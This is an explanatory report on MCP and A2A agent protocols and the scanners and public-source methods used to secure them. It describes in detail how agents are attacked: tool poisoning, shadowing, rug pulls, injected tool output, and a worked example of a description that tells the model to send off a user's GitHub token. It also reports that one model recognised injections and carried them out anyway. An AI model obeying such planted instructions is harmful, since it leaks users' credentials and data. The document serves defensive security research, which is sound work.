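# Open-source scanners and public-source intelligence for the security of AI agents

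## Agents, the two protocols and open-source intelligence

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions, carrying them out through other software and using the results to decide what to do next. An agent that arranges a trip might search a flight database, read a calendar and send an email. Two open standards are widely used: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to external tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent find another and delegate tasks to it.

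Under both standards, programs describe themselves in ordinary language and a model acts on the descriptions. An attacker who controls a description can therefore try to steer the agent. An operator who leaves a server open to the internet lets strangers use its tools. Software companies and independent researchers have published free scanners that check code, descriptions and live servers for such weaknesses. Researchers also search public records, such as software registries and logs of website certificates, to find agent systems and judge how exposed they are.

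### One request through MCP

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) gives as a reason that every new data source needed its own custom connection to the AI system. By July 2026, developers were downloading the project's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

In MCP, the host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates. The host runs a small component, called a client, for each server it connects to. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a simple format for calling a function in another program by name.

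Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* illustrates the exchange with a weather service. After connecting, the host sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in natural language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the parameters the tool accepts. The weather tool is called `weather_current` and has a one-sentence description and parameters for the location and units. The host combines these entries with those from its other servers and gives the full list to the model. If the user then asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model reads the descriptions, picks `weather_current` and fills in the parameters. The host intercepts the tool call, sends the server a `tools/call` request and adds the output (68°F, partly cloudy) to the conversation. The model then uses that output to answer.

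Text from the server thus reaches the model twice, as a description before the call and as output after it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, traces several classes of vulnerability to this arrangement, because the model treats the descriptions as trusted context when it decides what to run. One is tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The protocol's main safeguard is a recommendation in the *Tools* chapter of its specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications should make clear which tools the model can use. Each host's developers decide whether to follow it.

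A server may also change its tool list at any time. Clients are notified only if they have subscribed to these changes, and the protocol does not guarantee delivery. A server may return different tools to callers with different permissions, so a scanner that connects without logging in may inspect a shorter list than a customer's agent receives. Tool names are unique only within one server, so if two servers each offer a tool named `search`, the host has to distinguish them.

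The current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026. The release announcement describes the main change as a "stateless protocol core" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Earlier versions began every session with a handshake in which the client and server agreed on a version and on the features they supported. Now each request carries that information, and a client can send an optional discovery request to get a server's details in advance. Padilla's account of the protocol still starts with the handshake. A scanner needs to handle both forms as long as older servers remain in use.

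### Local servers, remote servers and login

A local MCP server runs on the user's machine. The host starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, which the specification calls stdio. Developers mostly distribute such servers as JavaScript or Python packages. As Padilla notes, they run under the user's identity and have access to the user's files and environment variables. Installing one means running someone else's program, and its tool descriptions do not limit what that program can do. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious local server can execute any command with the privileges of the AI application that launched it.

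Outsiders cannot reach a stdio server over the network. Some local servers use HTTP instead, which leaves them more exposed because other processes on the machine may be able to connect. An attacker can sometimes connect too, through a web page, by manipulating how a domain name resolves.

Remote servers receive requests over HTTP and usually serve many clients. Padilla describes how developers put them on hosting platforms such as Vercel, Railway or Hugging Face Spaces, which give each deployment a public hostname and do not add a login. Unless the developer adds access control, anyone who knows a server's address can list its tools and call them.

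The protocol does not oblige the developer to add it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), login is optional. A stdio server should take its credentials from its environment, for example a key in an environment variable. A remote server that restricts access should use OAuth 2.1, the web standard by which a user grants one application limited access to an account elsewhere without giving it a password. It works as follows:

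1. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it with a pointer to its login metadata.
2. From the metadata the client finds the authorization server, the service that issues tokens for this MCP server, and identifies itself there.
3. The user logs in through a browser and approves the access.
4. The client receives a token and attaches it to every later request.

Each token is valid for only one MCP server. That server must check that the authorization server issued the token for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. Without this rule, someone who stole a token for one service could use it at another. The July 2026 version tightened the third step. When the authorization server identifies itself in its reply, the client must check that this is the server it sent the user to.

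Login is optional, so a server that answers everyone conforms to the standard. A scanner that reports missing authentication has found an exposed server, but whether this is a flaw depends on the server's tools. Open access is reasonable for a public weather lookup but not for a tool that queries a customer database.

### One delegation through A2A

Google launched A2A in April 2025 to let agents, often from different companies, pass work to each other. The protocol is designed so that the client cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan, a point Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. In one of the guide's code samples, a client asks a remote agent for a driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.

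The client, say a planning agent, first fetches the other agent's Agent Card. This is a JSON file (structured text that programs can parse) that lists the agent's identity, its skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and the login it requires. A public agent keeps the file at a fixed path on its domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes two alternatives. An organisation can collect cards in a registry that clients search by skill, or a developer can configure the client with a particular card. The file was called `agent.json` until July 2025, so a survey that checks only the new path can miss agents that nobody has updated.

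The client compares the skills on the available cards with the job and chooses an agent. The card lists that agent's interfaces in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. It then sends its request in a message. The remote agent may simply reply to a quick question. Otherwise it opens a task with its own identifier. The task moves from "submitted" to "working", may pause if the agent needs more information or a login, and ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. While the task is open, the client can check its status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the remote agent an address to post them to. The remote agent returns the result, in this case the route, as an "artifact". It may have called MCP servers of its own to produce the route, and the client cannot see which ones.

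This limits what an outsider can inspect. An MCP server returns an entry for every tool the caller may use. An A2A agent publishes only a summary of itself, and there is an incentive to make that summary attractive because other agents read the skills when they decide where to send work. Ghumare likens the example requests on a card to product copy. Version 1.0 of the protocol introduced signed cards. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents them as a way to verify identity. A valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent does what the card describes.

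In the usual set-up, anyone can fetch an agent's card, but the address that accepts tasks requires a login, so a public card doesn't mean that anyone can use the agent.

### Who governs the protocols

The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both standards. It is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other shared software projects. The fund announced its formation on 9 December 2025, with MCP among its first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic donated MCP at that point and co-founded the fund with Block and OpenAI (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*).

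A2A arrived later, and Google donated it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. That August, IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into it. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. In April, Microsoft (2026) listed Amazon's cloud division AWS, Cisco and Google among the companies on the project's technical steering committee. Cisco also publishes free scanners for both protocols. A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

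### Public code and public information

"Open source" has two largely unrelated meanings in this field. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, reuse and change under its licence. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is information that an investigator gathers from publicly available sources. A company can do OSINT with commercial software whose code is secret, and a developer can run an open-source scanner on private files.

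OSINT research on agents usually starts with passive discovery, finding systems through records that others have already published, without contacting the systems themselves. Padilla used eleven sources of such records. They include certificate transparency logs, which publicly list the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections and so reveal hostnames. They also include code-hosting sites, package registries, directories of MCP servers, and the databases of companies such as Censys and Shodan that scan the whole internet. Padilla needed so many because MCP servers have no fixed network port and no complete register, and no single source covered them adequately. Database entries can also be out of date, since a server may have moved, changed or disappeared after it was recorded.

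Active probing settles such doubts by sending requests to the live system to learn what it is or how it behaves. Some probes are much more intrusive than others. Fetching an Agent Card from its public path is a probe, but the protocol is designed for such requests. A `tools/list` request is more intrusive and reveals what a server can do. Calling a tool with test input may run a command or change data on somebody else's machine, so researchers who do this need limits on what they send and a way to report what they find.

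### How a scanner examines its target

Static analysis means examining code or text without running it. It is safe and uses few enough resources to cover tens of thousands of packages. Padilla, who built a tool for testing live servers, objects that static analysis cannot show how a deployed server enforces access, and that the deployed version may differ from the one in the registry.

In dynamic testing, the scanner runs the system or sends it requests and observes the result. This can confirm that a flaw can be exploited in practice, but it covers only the behaviour that the test triggers. A server that needs an account or a paid key may not run properly without one.

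However a scanner collects its material, it also needs a way to decide what is harmful. Pattern rules match fixed features, such as a suspicious phrase in a description or a dangerous function in the code. They are fast and give the same result every time, but rewording can defeat them, and harmless text that contains the phrase will trigger them.

An LLM judge is a language model that answers a question about text or code, such as whether a tool's description contains instructions unrelated to the tool. It can recognise a harmful request in wording that no rule covers. However, its verdict may vary between runs, and the inspected text may include instructions aimed at the judge.

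### Precision, recall and false-positive rate

Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 tool descriptions, of which 20 are poisoned. It flags 50, and 15 of those are poisoned.

| | Poisoned | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the scanner's reports that are correct (15 of 50, or 30%). Recall is the share of real problems that the scanner reports (15 of 20, or 75%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (35 of 980, or about 3.6%).

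Seven out of ten alarms in this example are false, even with a false-positive rate of only 3.6%, because harmless descriptions far outnumber poisoned ones. On a test set of 500 poisoned and 500 harmless descriptions, a scanner with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag 375 of the poisoned descriptions and about 18 of the harmless ones, giving a precision of 95%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to what share of alarms will be false in a real registry, where attacks are rare.

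To calculate recall, researchers have to know about all 20 poisoned descriptions, including the five that the scanner missed. They can know this if they plant the flaws themselves or label a test set by hand. On live servers they can usually check only what the scanner flagged, so they can calculate its precision but not its recall.

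## The weaknesses that scanners look for

A malicious MCP server attacks the people who install it, so inspectors look for instructions hidden in its descriptions or code that sends data where it shouldn't. A legitimate server may have flaws that let strangers attack it over the network or let text steer an agent into misusing it. To find these flaws, inspectors look for ordinary programming mistakes and missing safeguards.

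Research on MCP servers is divided in the same way. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the server's developer is the attacker and that the user, host and model are all honest. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) treats the client as the untrusted party and excludes the effects of prompt injection on the model. Its static analysis found at least one weakness in 191 of 222 open-source Python servers (86%). The two code analysers used on every server would pass a server with clean code and a poisoned description. Scanners that concentrate on descriptions can miss problems in the code, and one of them caught only 4 of 120 malicious servers that Zhao and colleagues generated.

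### Text that steers the model

Attackers can poison a tool's name or parameter schema as well as its description, and the model can't check any of this text against the code. Zhao and colleagues distinguish several aims. A description may exaggerate a tool's usefulness so that the model picks the tool more often. A restaurant-booking tool may request health data, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions. Another tool's description may say that the tool must run after all other tools and receive their output for a "security check".

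All of this text appears in the reply to `tools/list`, so tool poisoning is easy to look for. A scanner can search for orders addressed to the model, mentions of other tools or sensitive files, and characters that are invisible on screen. The request for health data contains none of these, so an inspector has to judge whether a booking tool needs it. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested a pattern-matching scanner with the commonly recommended description checks. The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and also flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions, a rate that would produce 720 false alarms across 10,000 harmless tools. Nineteen of the scenarios used routes other than the description field, such as the parameter schema or the tool's output.

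Injection through tool output takes effect after the agent calls a tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight. The tool books it, then returns a message telling the agent to reserve a particular hotel as well. A malicious developer can write such a message into the server. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a legitimate server can also pass one on, because tools fetch web pages, emails and code repositories in which outsiders have planted instructions. A scanner that inspects the legitimate server will find nothing wrong with its code or description. At most, it can note that the tool brings in text from outside.

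A scanner can catch a malicious server's output before an agent uses the tool only by finding the text in the source code or calling the tool with an input that triggers it. Some defences filter output at run time instead. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model that screened each response before the agent read it. Such a filter can withhold the text from the agent, but it can't undo any damage the tool has already done on the server's side.

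A malicious server can use names to impersonate a trusted one. It might call itself the official server of a payment company, or offer a tool with the same name as one the user already trusts. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), many clients cannot specify which server's tool they mean, so a request may go to the wrong one. A scanner that checks one server at a time will find nothing odd about the name. To detect impersonation, a scanner has to compare the tool lists of every server in the user's configuration, or check the server against a list of known publishers.

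### Servers that change after approval

A rug pull defeats any one-time inspection. The operator of a remote server can change its tools or code at any time. For a local server, the launch command may make the host fetch the newest version of the package at every start, so a user who has read the code once may be running different code the next day. The NSA notes that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without new approval. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The new instruction led the agent to expose messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

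Scanners can detect silent changes to descriptions by storing a fingerprint of each one and comparing it with a new fingerprint at the next scan. Most mismatches may be routine improvements, though, and the comparison does not detect attacks that change only the code.

The npm package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark service, became malicious in an update. The security company Koi, which disclosed the case, found that 15 earlier versions had worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. To the agent, the tool still appeared to work normally. The developer had also impersonated Postmark by copying the code from the company's own project and publishing it under the same name. A scanner could have caught the change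 by comparing the new code with the previous version, or by sending a test email and inspecting the recipients.

Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The scale is much less certain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% of them were in active use and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, which is little more than one week at Koi's rate, so Koi's estimate looks high. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not help people who had already installed it. On 26 September, OSV's public database of malicious and vulnerable packages added an entry for it, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). Since then, scanners have only needed to compare version numbers to find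 the bad releases.

Unpinned dependencies create the same weakness. A dependency is a package that the server's own code relies on, and developers pin it by naming the exact version to install. Without a pin, anyone who takes over the package can deliver new code to every server that uses it. Scanners can easily find unpinned dependencies in the launch command and the list of dependencies, but this shows only that an attack is possible. Pinning also means that a user who stays on an old version misses security fixes.

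### Programming flaws

Command injection occurs when a server builds an operating-system command from a parameter and part of that parameter runs as a separate command. With MCP, the model fills in the parameters and may take the text from a web page that an attacker wrote. Wang and colleagues describe servers that pass such input unchecked to functions that execute code. Static analysis can trace the parameter to the dangerous function, but it may be wrong about whether a check along the way is adequate. A dynamic test sends a harmless command and looks for its effect.

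Path traversal affects tools that open files. An attacker supplies a file path with steps up to parent folders, which lead outside the folder the tool should be confined to. The attacker may then read passwords or keys elsewhere on the machine. Static analysis traces the path parameter to the function that opens the file, while a tester can request a harmless file outside the permitted folder.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send requests to an address the attacker cannot reach directly, often inside a company's network. On cloud machines, a request to one such address can return login credentials. A tool that fetches any address it receives is a likely place to find this weakness. A researcher can test the tool by giving it the address of a machine they control and checking whether a request arrives. A request proves little if the tool is meant to fetch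 web pages, so the researcher must check whether it refuses internal addresses.

MCP clients are vulnerable to the same attack. During login, a client fetches several addresses supplied by the server, and a malicious server can supply internal ones, according to the Model Context Protocol's security documentation. A scanner that examines only servers' source code will not detect whether a particular client checks those addresses.

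Leaked secrets are passwords, keys or tokens in places where others can read them. Many have a recognisable format, so pattern rules find them well in source code and configuration files. Checking whether a key still works usually requires trying it, and trying someone else's key is an intrusion. Secrets that end up in logs or in the model's context appear only while the system runs.

The other well-documented case from 2025 is a flaw in mcp-remote, a free client-side program. Many hosts at the time could connect only to local servers, and mcp-remote passed their messages on to remote ones. During login, the remote server sent mcp-remote an address to open in the user's browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) showed that a hostile server could send an address that ran commands on the user's machine. The attacker had full control over the commands on Windows, while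 on macOS and Linux JFrog could start programs but had limited control over what they did.

The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. The maintainer fixed it in version 0.1.16. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation on the day of disclosure, 9 July 2025, according to the public record reproduced by GCVE (2025). Unlike postmark-mcp, which was an attack on real users, this is a demonstrated weakness. A scanner would find it by checking the installed version, not the tool descriptions. The Model Context Protocol now requires clients to accept only web addresses for login and forbids them to open those addresses through a command shell.

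### Missing login and misused tokens

A scanner can test for missing authentication by sending a single `tools/list` request without a token. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey in which 40.55% of 7,973 remote servers had no authentication, though some of those may not need it.

Servers that require a login can still give users access they shouldn't have. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, from a course for security testers, explains that a developer may leave a tool off the list for some users without blocking their calls to it. A scanner that reads only the list would report the tool as absent. PortSwigger also covers login checks that let a request through when the check itself fails, and servers that accept a session number as proof of identity. The stateless version of MCP has no sessions, but a server may still issue an identifier for something like a shopping cart. If the server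 doesn't check who presents the identifier, anyone who guesses one can access another user's cart.

An MCP server must not accept and forward other services' tokens. A server that does has a flaw called token passthrough. The service receiving the token may assume that the MCP server has already checked it. The receiving service's logs may also show the wrong sender, which makes an incident harder to investigate. To test for this flaw from outside, a researcher needs a valid token for a different service. Looking for the missing check is easier with access to the source code.

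People often call this the "confused deputy" problem, an old name for tricking a program into misusing authority that it legitimately holds. Model Context Protocol treats the confused deputy as a separate attack that token passthrough can also cause. It concerns an MCP server that acts as a proxy, meaning that it connects its users to another company's service:

1. The proxy identifies itself to that service with the same fixed ID for all its users. When a user approves access, the service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
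2. The attacker registers a client of their own with the proxy and sends the user a link that starts a new login.
3. The service recognises the cookie and the fixed ID, and skips the approval screen.
4. The proxy sends the resulting login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can now act as the user.

The proxy can prevent this by asking the user to approve each client separately before contacting the service. A scanner can look for that approval step in the code, but it needs test accounts to confirm the flaw on a live proxy.

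### Dangerous tool chains

Tools that each behave as intended can still be dangerous in combination. NSA gives the example of the GitHub MCP server, where a user could grant the agent access to all repositories, private and public. An attacker who steered the agent could have it read a private repository and publish the contents in a public one. Both actions are legitimate uses of the tools. The same problem can arise when one tool writes a file and another runs it.

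To find such chains, a scanner must classify what each tool can read, change or send, and consider the tools of all connected servers together. But many useful agents need these combinations. An email assistant has to read private messages and send new ones, so a scanner that flags every such pair will produce many warnings about agents that are working as intended.

### How often the attacks succeed

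Zhao and colleagues organised the attacks by the part of the server that carries them. Their twelve classes cover tools, resources (data that a server offers for reading) and prompts (text templates that a user selects). They built one malicious server for each class and tried most of them in three hosts (Claude Desktop, Cursor and fast-agent), with 15 trials for each pairing of host and model. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025 or earlier.

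| Class | What carries the attack | Average success |
|---|---|---:|
| A1 | Server name, description or login details | 94% |
| A2 | Launch and connection settings | 100% |
| A3 | Code that runs when the server starts | 100% |
| A4 | Tool names, descriptions and schemas | 89.3% |
| A5 | Code inside a tool | 100% |
| A6 | Tool output | 100% |
| A7 | Resource descriptions | 66.7% |
| A8 | Code behind a resource | 100% |
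| A9 | Resource content | 67.8% |
| A10 | Prompt descriptions | Not measured |
| A11 | Code behind a prompt | 100% |
| A12 | Prompt text | 46.7% |

The A7 figure comes from a separate test of the five models, because the hosts did not let a model choose resources. A10 targets the human user, so it has no reported rate. The reported A12 average is doubtful, because the six individual rates listed for it average 61.1%.

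Most of the 100% success rates depend little on the model. In A3, A5, A8 and A11, the malicious code runs without any host checking whether it matches the server's stated purpose, so a better model would not have stopped it. The host strongly affected the attacks that work through text. With GPT-4o, the poisoned description always succeeded in fast-agent and never in Cursor. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt (the host's standing instructions to the model), the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. Each class had only one server, so other wordings might have produced quite different rates.

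Newer models resist poisoned text far better, though the improvement is uneven. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their 45 scenarios on 18 models, using 11 agent frameworks and one direct connection without a framework. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of cases overall, ranging from 0.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway. Most successful cases were counted as such because the agent had issued the attacker's tool call. In 12.1% of successful cases, a secret demonstrably reached the attacker's server.

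None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence. Pydantic AI did better than most, at 16.6%, because it happens to reject duplicate tool names. The researchers reported the problem in five disclosures to four vendors, who rejected all five.

These results contrast with those of *When the Manual Lies* (2026), which tested older models and found that the most capable were often the most vulnerable. GPT-4o obeyed poisoned descriptions almost every time. The paper's explanation was that capable models followed every detail of a description, including the malicious ones. Capable models have evidently since become better at telling which instructions to refuse.

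Other attacks have not weakened in the same way. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two generations of models on a version of MCP for web browsers. Attacks through the wording of tools were mostly less effective against the newer models, but two attacks on the protocol itself, which had always succeeded against the older models, still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time. Birhan and colleagues measured a mean success rate of 64.4% across nine models and 25 types of attack. Attacks succeeded in 44.3% of trials even against Claude Opus 4.7, the most resistant model. The researchers' set includes attacks hidden from the model, such as a server that opens a remote connection to the machine while reporting that the task went well. These attacks probably explain much of why their rates are so much higher than Shaikh and Montaruli's.

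For users of the most resistant models, a scanner that checks only descriptions covers a shrinking part of the risk. Scanners still need to inspect code, permissions and login.

### The OWASP list and the NSA's guidance

OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software security risks, is compiling a top ten for MCP. The list was still in beta in November 2026. Its entries correspond only loosely to the weaknesses above:

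| OWASP entry | Nearest weaknesses |
|---|---|
| MCP01 Token mismanagement and secret exposure | Leaked secrets |
| MCP02 Privilege escalation via scope creep | Excessive permissions, dangerous tool chains |
| MCP03 Tool poisoning | Tool poisoning, malicious tool output |
| MCP04 Supply chain attacks and dependency tampering | Rug pulls, unpinned dependencies |
| MCP05 Command injection and execution | Command injection |
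| MCP06 Prompt injection via contextual payloads | Injection through tool output |
| MCP07 Insufficient authentication and authorization | Missing login, token passthrough |
| MCP08 Lack of audit and telemetry | None |
| MCP09 Shadow MCP servers | None |
| MCP10 Context injection and over-sharing | None |

OWASP uses "tool poisoning" more broadly than most researchers do, to include compromised tools and their outputs. A scanner that reads only tool descriptions may therefore be advertised as covering MCP03 but miss much of what the entry describes. SSRF and path traversal have no entries of their own. The last three entries mostly concern how an organisation runs its agents: whether it keeps logs, knows which servers its staff have installed, and prevents data from one task leaking into another. Inspecting a single server's code is not enough to determine any of these.

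The NSA gives more attention to such operational problems. Its guidance criticises the protocol for leaving developers to handle the expiry and revocation of tokens, and recommends detailed logs and tight limits on what each tool can access. It also advises organisations to scan their networks regularly for MCP servers, and names Cisco's MCP Scanner as one tool for this. The scans should look for servers that don't require a login, outdated versions, unexpected internet connections and unapproved installations. An organisation needs a list of approved servers to recognise the unapproved ones.

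## Snyk Agent Scan: checking tool descriptions on a developer's machine

Snyk Agent Scan is a free command-line program that finds the MCP servers set up on a developer's computer and checks the text they give to the model. It began in April 2025 under the name mcp-scan. Its first developers worked at Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company that spun off from the university ETH Zurich in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025).

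### From mcp-scan to Agent Scan

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, gave tool poisoning its name. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer connected the code editor Cursor to a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read the user's private login key and MCP configuration file, which often holds passwords for other services, and to pass both in an extra parameter. The agent did so. Cursor's confirmation dialog did not show the full parameters, so the user could not see that the key was leaving the machine.

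In a second experiment, the adding tool's description contained instructions about an email tool on a different, trusted server. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The attack worked without the user ever using the adding tool. Invariant Labs called this shadowing, and advised hosts to store a fingerprint of each tool description to detect later changes.

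The company released mcp-scan ten days later. Snyk, a larger security company, announced on 24 June 2025 that it had bought Invariant Labs (Snyk, 2025), and in July the team added a check for dangerous combinations of tools. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, has a record from 16 February 2026 of the scanner under its present name. By then or soon after, version 0.4 had extended the scanner to agent skills, which are files of instructions that teach an agent how to do a task.

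Ecosyste.ms dates version 0.6.0 to mid-August 2026. Earlier versions reported each problem with a fixed code, but this one reports "risk indicators" with scores. Snyk has since made the same change to its main command-line tool, according to its *Product Updates*. Snyk warns that the names and scores may change again without notice, so a user who compares scans over several months should keep to one version.

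### Finding the servers and collecting their text

A scan starts with the configuration files of the AI applications on the machine. TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, a copy of the project's README for version 0.6, lists 14 such applications, including Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Claude Code and Codex. For two of these, OpenClaw and Amp, the scanner finds skills but no MCP servers. For Gemini CLI, it finds servers in the user's own settings but not servers in a project's folder. A clean report therefore covers only the servers the scanner found.

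The scanner then connects to each server. It starts local servers with the launch command in the configuration file, and reaches remote ones using the address and any login details in that file. By default it gives up after ten seconds. Since an untrusted configuration could point the scanner at an internal address, version 0.6 blocks the addresses that provide credentials on cloud machines, and it doesn't follow redirects. Snyk acknowledges that this leaves a gap, because a domain name can resolve to a different address between the check and the connection.

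The scanner collects the names and descriptions of each server's tools, prompts and resources. The `inspect` command prints them and stops, while the default command goes on to analyse them.

### Checking the descriptions

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* explains the findings that the older versions report for MCP servers:

| Code | Finding |
|---|---|
| E001 | A tool description contains a prompt injection |
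| E002 | A description refers to a tool on another server |
| E003 | A description gives instructions that interfere with what the agent is doing |
| W001 | A description contains a suspicious word, such as "ignore" or "important" |
| W003 | A description has changed |
| TF001 | Several tools together could leak private data |
| TF002 | Several tools together could do irreversible damage |

Codes starting with E require action, and codes starting with W are warnings. W001 will flag many harmless descriptions, since an honest developer may well call a parameter important. E002 would catch the attack on Cursor's emails, because the adding tool had no good reason to mention an email tool. E003 needs more judgement because ordinary descriptions often tell the model when to use a tool or how to format a date, although Invariant Labs holds that tools should not instruct the agent at all.

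### Fingerprints

W003 depends on a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing even one character in practice gives a different one. On the first scan, the program stores a hash of every tool description. According to *MCP-Scan* (2025), a developer's guide to the tool, the program recalculates the hashes on later scans and warns about any mismatch.

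A mismatch may be a routine improvement, so someone has to read the new description. Later scans compare hashes with those from the first scan, so if a description was already poisoned then and the other checks missed it, its hash will keep matching.

The basic scan also runs only when the user starts it, so it can miss changes between scans. In the WhatsApp demonstration cited by the NSA, the malicious server changed its instructions after its second use. A scan at installation would have stored the harmless version, and the next scan might have come after the messages had leaked. In 2025 mcp-scan also offered a proxy that monitored traffic between the host and its servers in real time (Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan*). The README for version 0.6 doesn't describe such a proxy, though it does describe regular background scans for companies. It also doesn't list changed descriptions among the risks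 that the new version scores, so anyone who relies on fingerprints should test whether their version still compares them.

### Combinations of tools

An agent with 20 tools can use them in more than a million different combinations (2 to the power of 20), far too many to test one by one. The method that Invariant Labs (2025) introduced in July 2025, toxic flow analysis, instead maps the possible sequences of tool calls and labels each tool by what it can do. A data leak needs tools that fill three roles:

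- bringing in text that an attacker could have written, such as a web page
- reading private data
- sending information to where the attacker can see it.

One tool may fill all three roles. An email tool, for example, receives messages from strangers, reads private correspondence and sends mail. To find destructive flows, the scanner looks for a source of untrusted text together with a tool that can do something irreversible, such as delete files or transfer money.

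The scanner issues a warning based on the labels alone, without attempting the attack. Whether the attack would work depends on the model and on what the host asks the user to confirm. Version 0.6 reports exposure to untrusted or private data and destructive capabilities as separate risks. Its README mentions toxic flows only for older versions, so users of 0.6 may have to spot dangerous combinations of these risks themselves.

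Scores of this kind also make it hard to interpret Snyk's headline figure that one in 12 developers with MCP servers has a high or critical finding. Snyk's commercial service rates tools partly on what they can do, including running system commands and moving money, so a legitimate but powerful tool could count towards the figure. It is not an estimate of how many developers have a malicious server.

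### What leaves the machine

On the user's computer, the scanner finds the configuration files, contacts the servers and stores the scan's records. The analysis is split between local checks and a service that Snyk runs. The README doesn't say which checks run locally and which run on the service, but the launch post, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), says that the company's online service used models to help identify malicious instructions. Rubinlake's *Agent Scan* describes the analysis of skills as a combination of LLM judges and fixed rules.

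Version 0.6 removes secrets, then sends to Snyk details of the AI applications, server configurations, tool names and descriptions, and skill content. Snyk says it does not store or log the contents and results of tool calls. A company may still object, because descriptions of its internal tools can reveal a lot about its systems. The 2025 version had a local-only option, according to MCP Market's *MCP Scan*, but Gearscope (2026), a review site that tried the scanner in May 2026, found none. Gearscope also found that the scan would not run without a Snyk account, but `inspect` would.

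Agent Scan's code is public under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the models that evaluate the descriptions run in Snyk's service, so outsiders cannot examine them by reading the code. Snyk also treats large-scale scanning through the standard service, such as a survey of a whole registry, as abuse and blocks the accounts responsible. It offers registries a separate arrangement.

### A poisoned description and its report

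Snyk's *How to Detect Tool Poisoning in MCP Server Security* (2025) works through a small server that looks up JavaScript packages in the npm registry. One of its tools finds packages by name, and a harmless description of it would be little more than "searches the npm registry for a package by its name".

The poisoned description keeps that statement and adds instructions for the model, marked as important. Before any search, the model must open a settings file, extract the user's GitHub access token and send it to a web address that looks like npm's. The instructions describe this as a login that will bring better results and premium packages. A user who asks for a charting library may never see any of this.

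When Snyk's developer ran mcp-scan, the scanner found the server through the configuration files and reported a prompt injection in the description. Older versions report this as code E001, for which the recommended response is to deactivate the tool immediately. The word "important" is also on the W001 list. A sample report on Snyk's website includes an error for prompt injection, a warning about the description, and two toxic-flow warnings, one for a data leak and one for a destructive action. If an earlier scan had stored the harmless description, the fingerprint check would also have reported the change.

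The same server has a second tool, which fetches information about a package and has a harmless one-line description. But its code is open to command injection because it inserts the package name directly into an operating-system command. The poisoned tool's code passes its search term safely. A scanner that checked only descriptions would not flag the tool with the flawed code.

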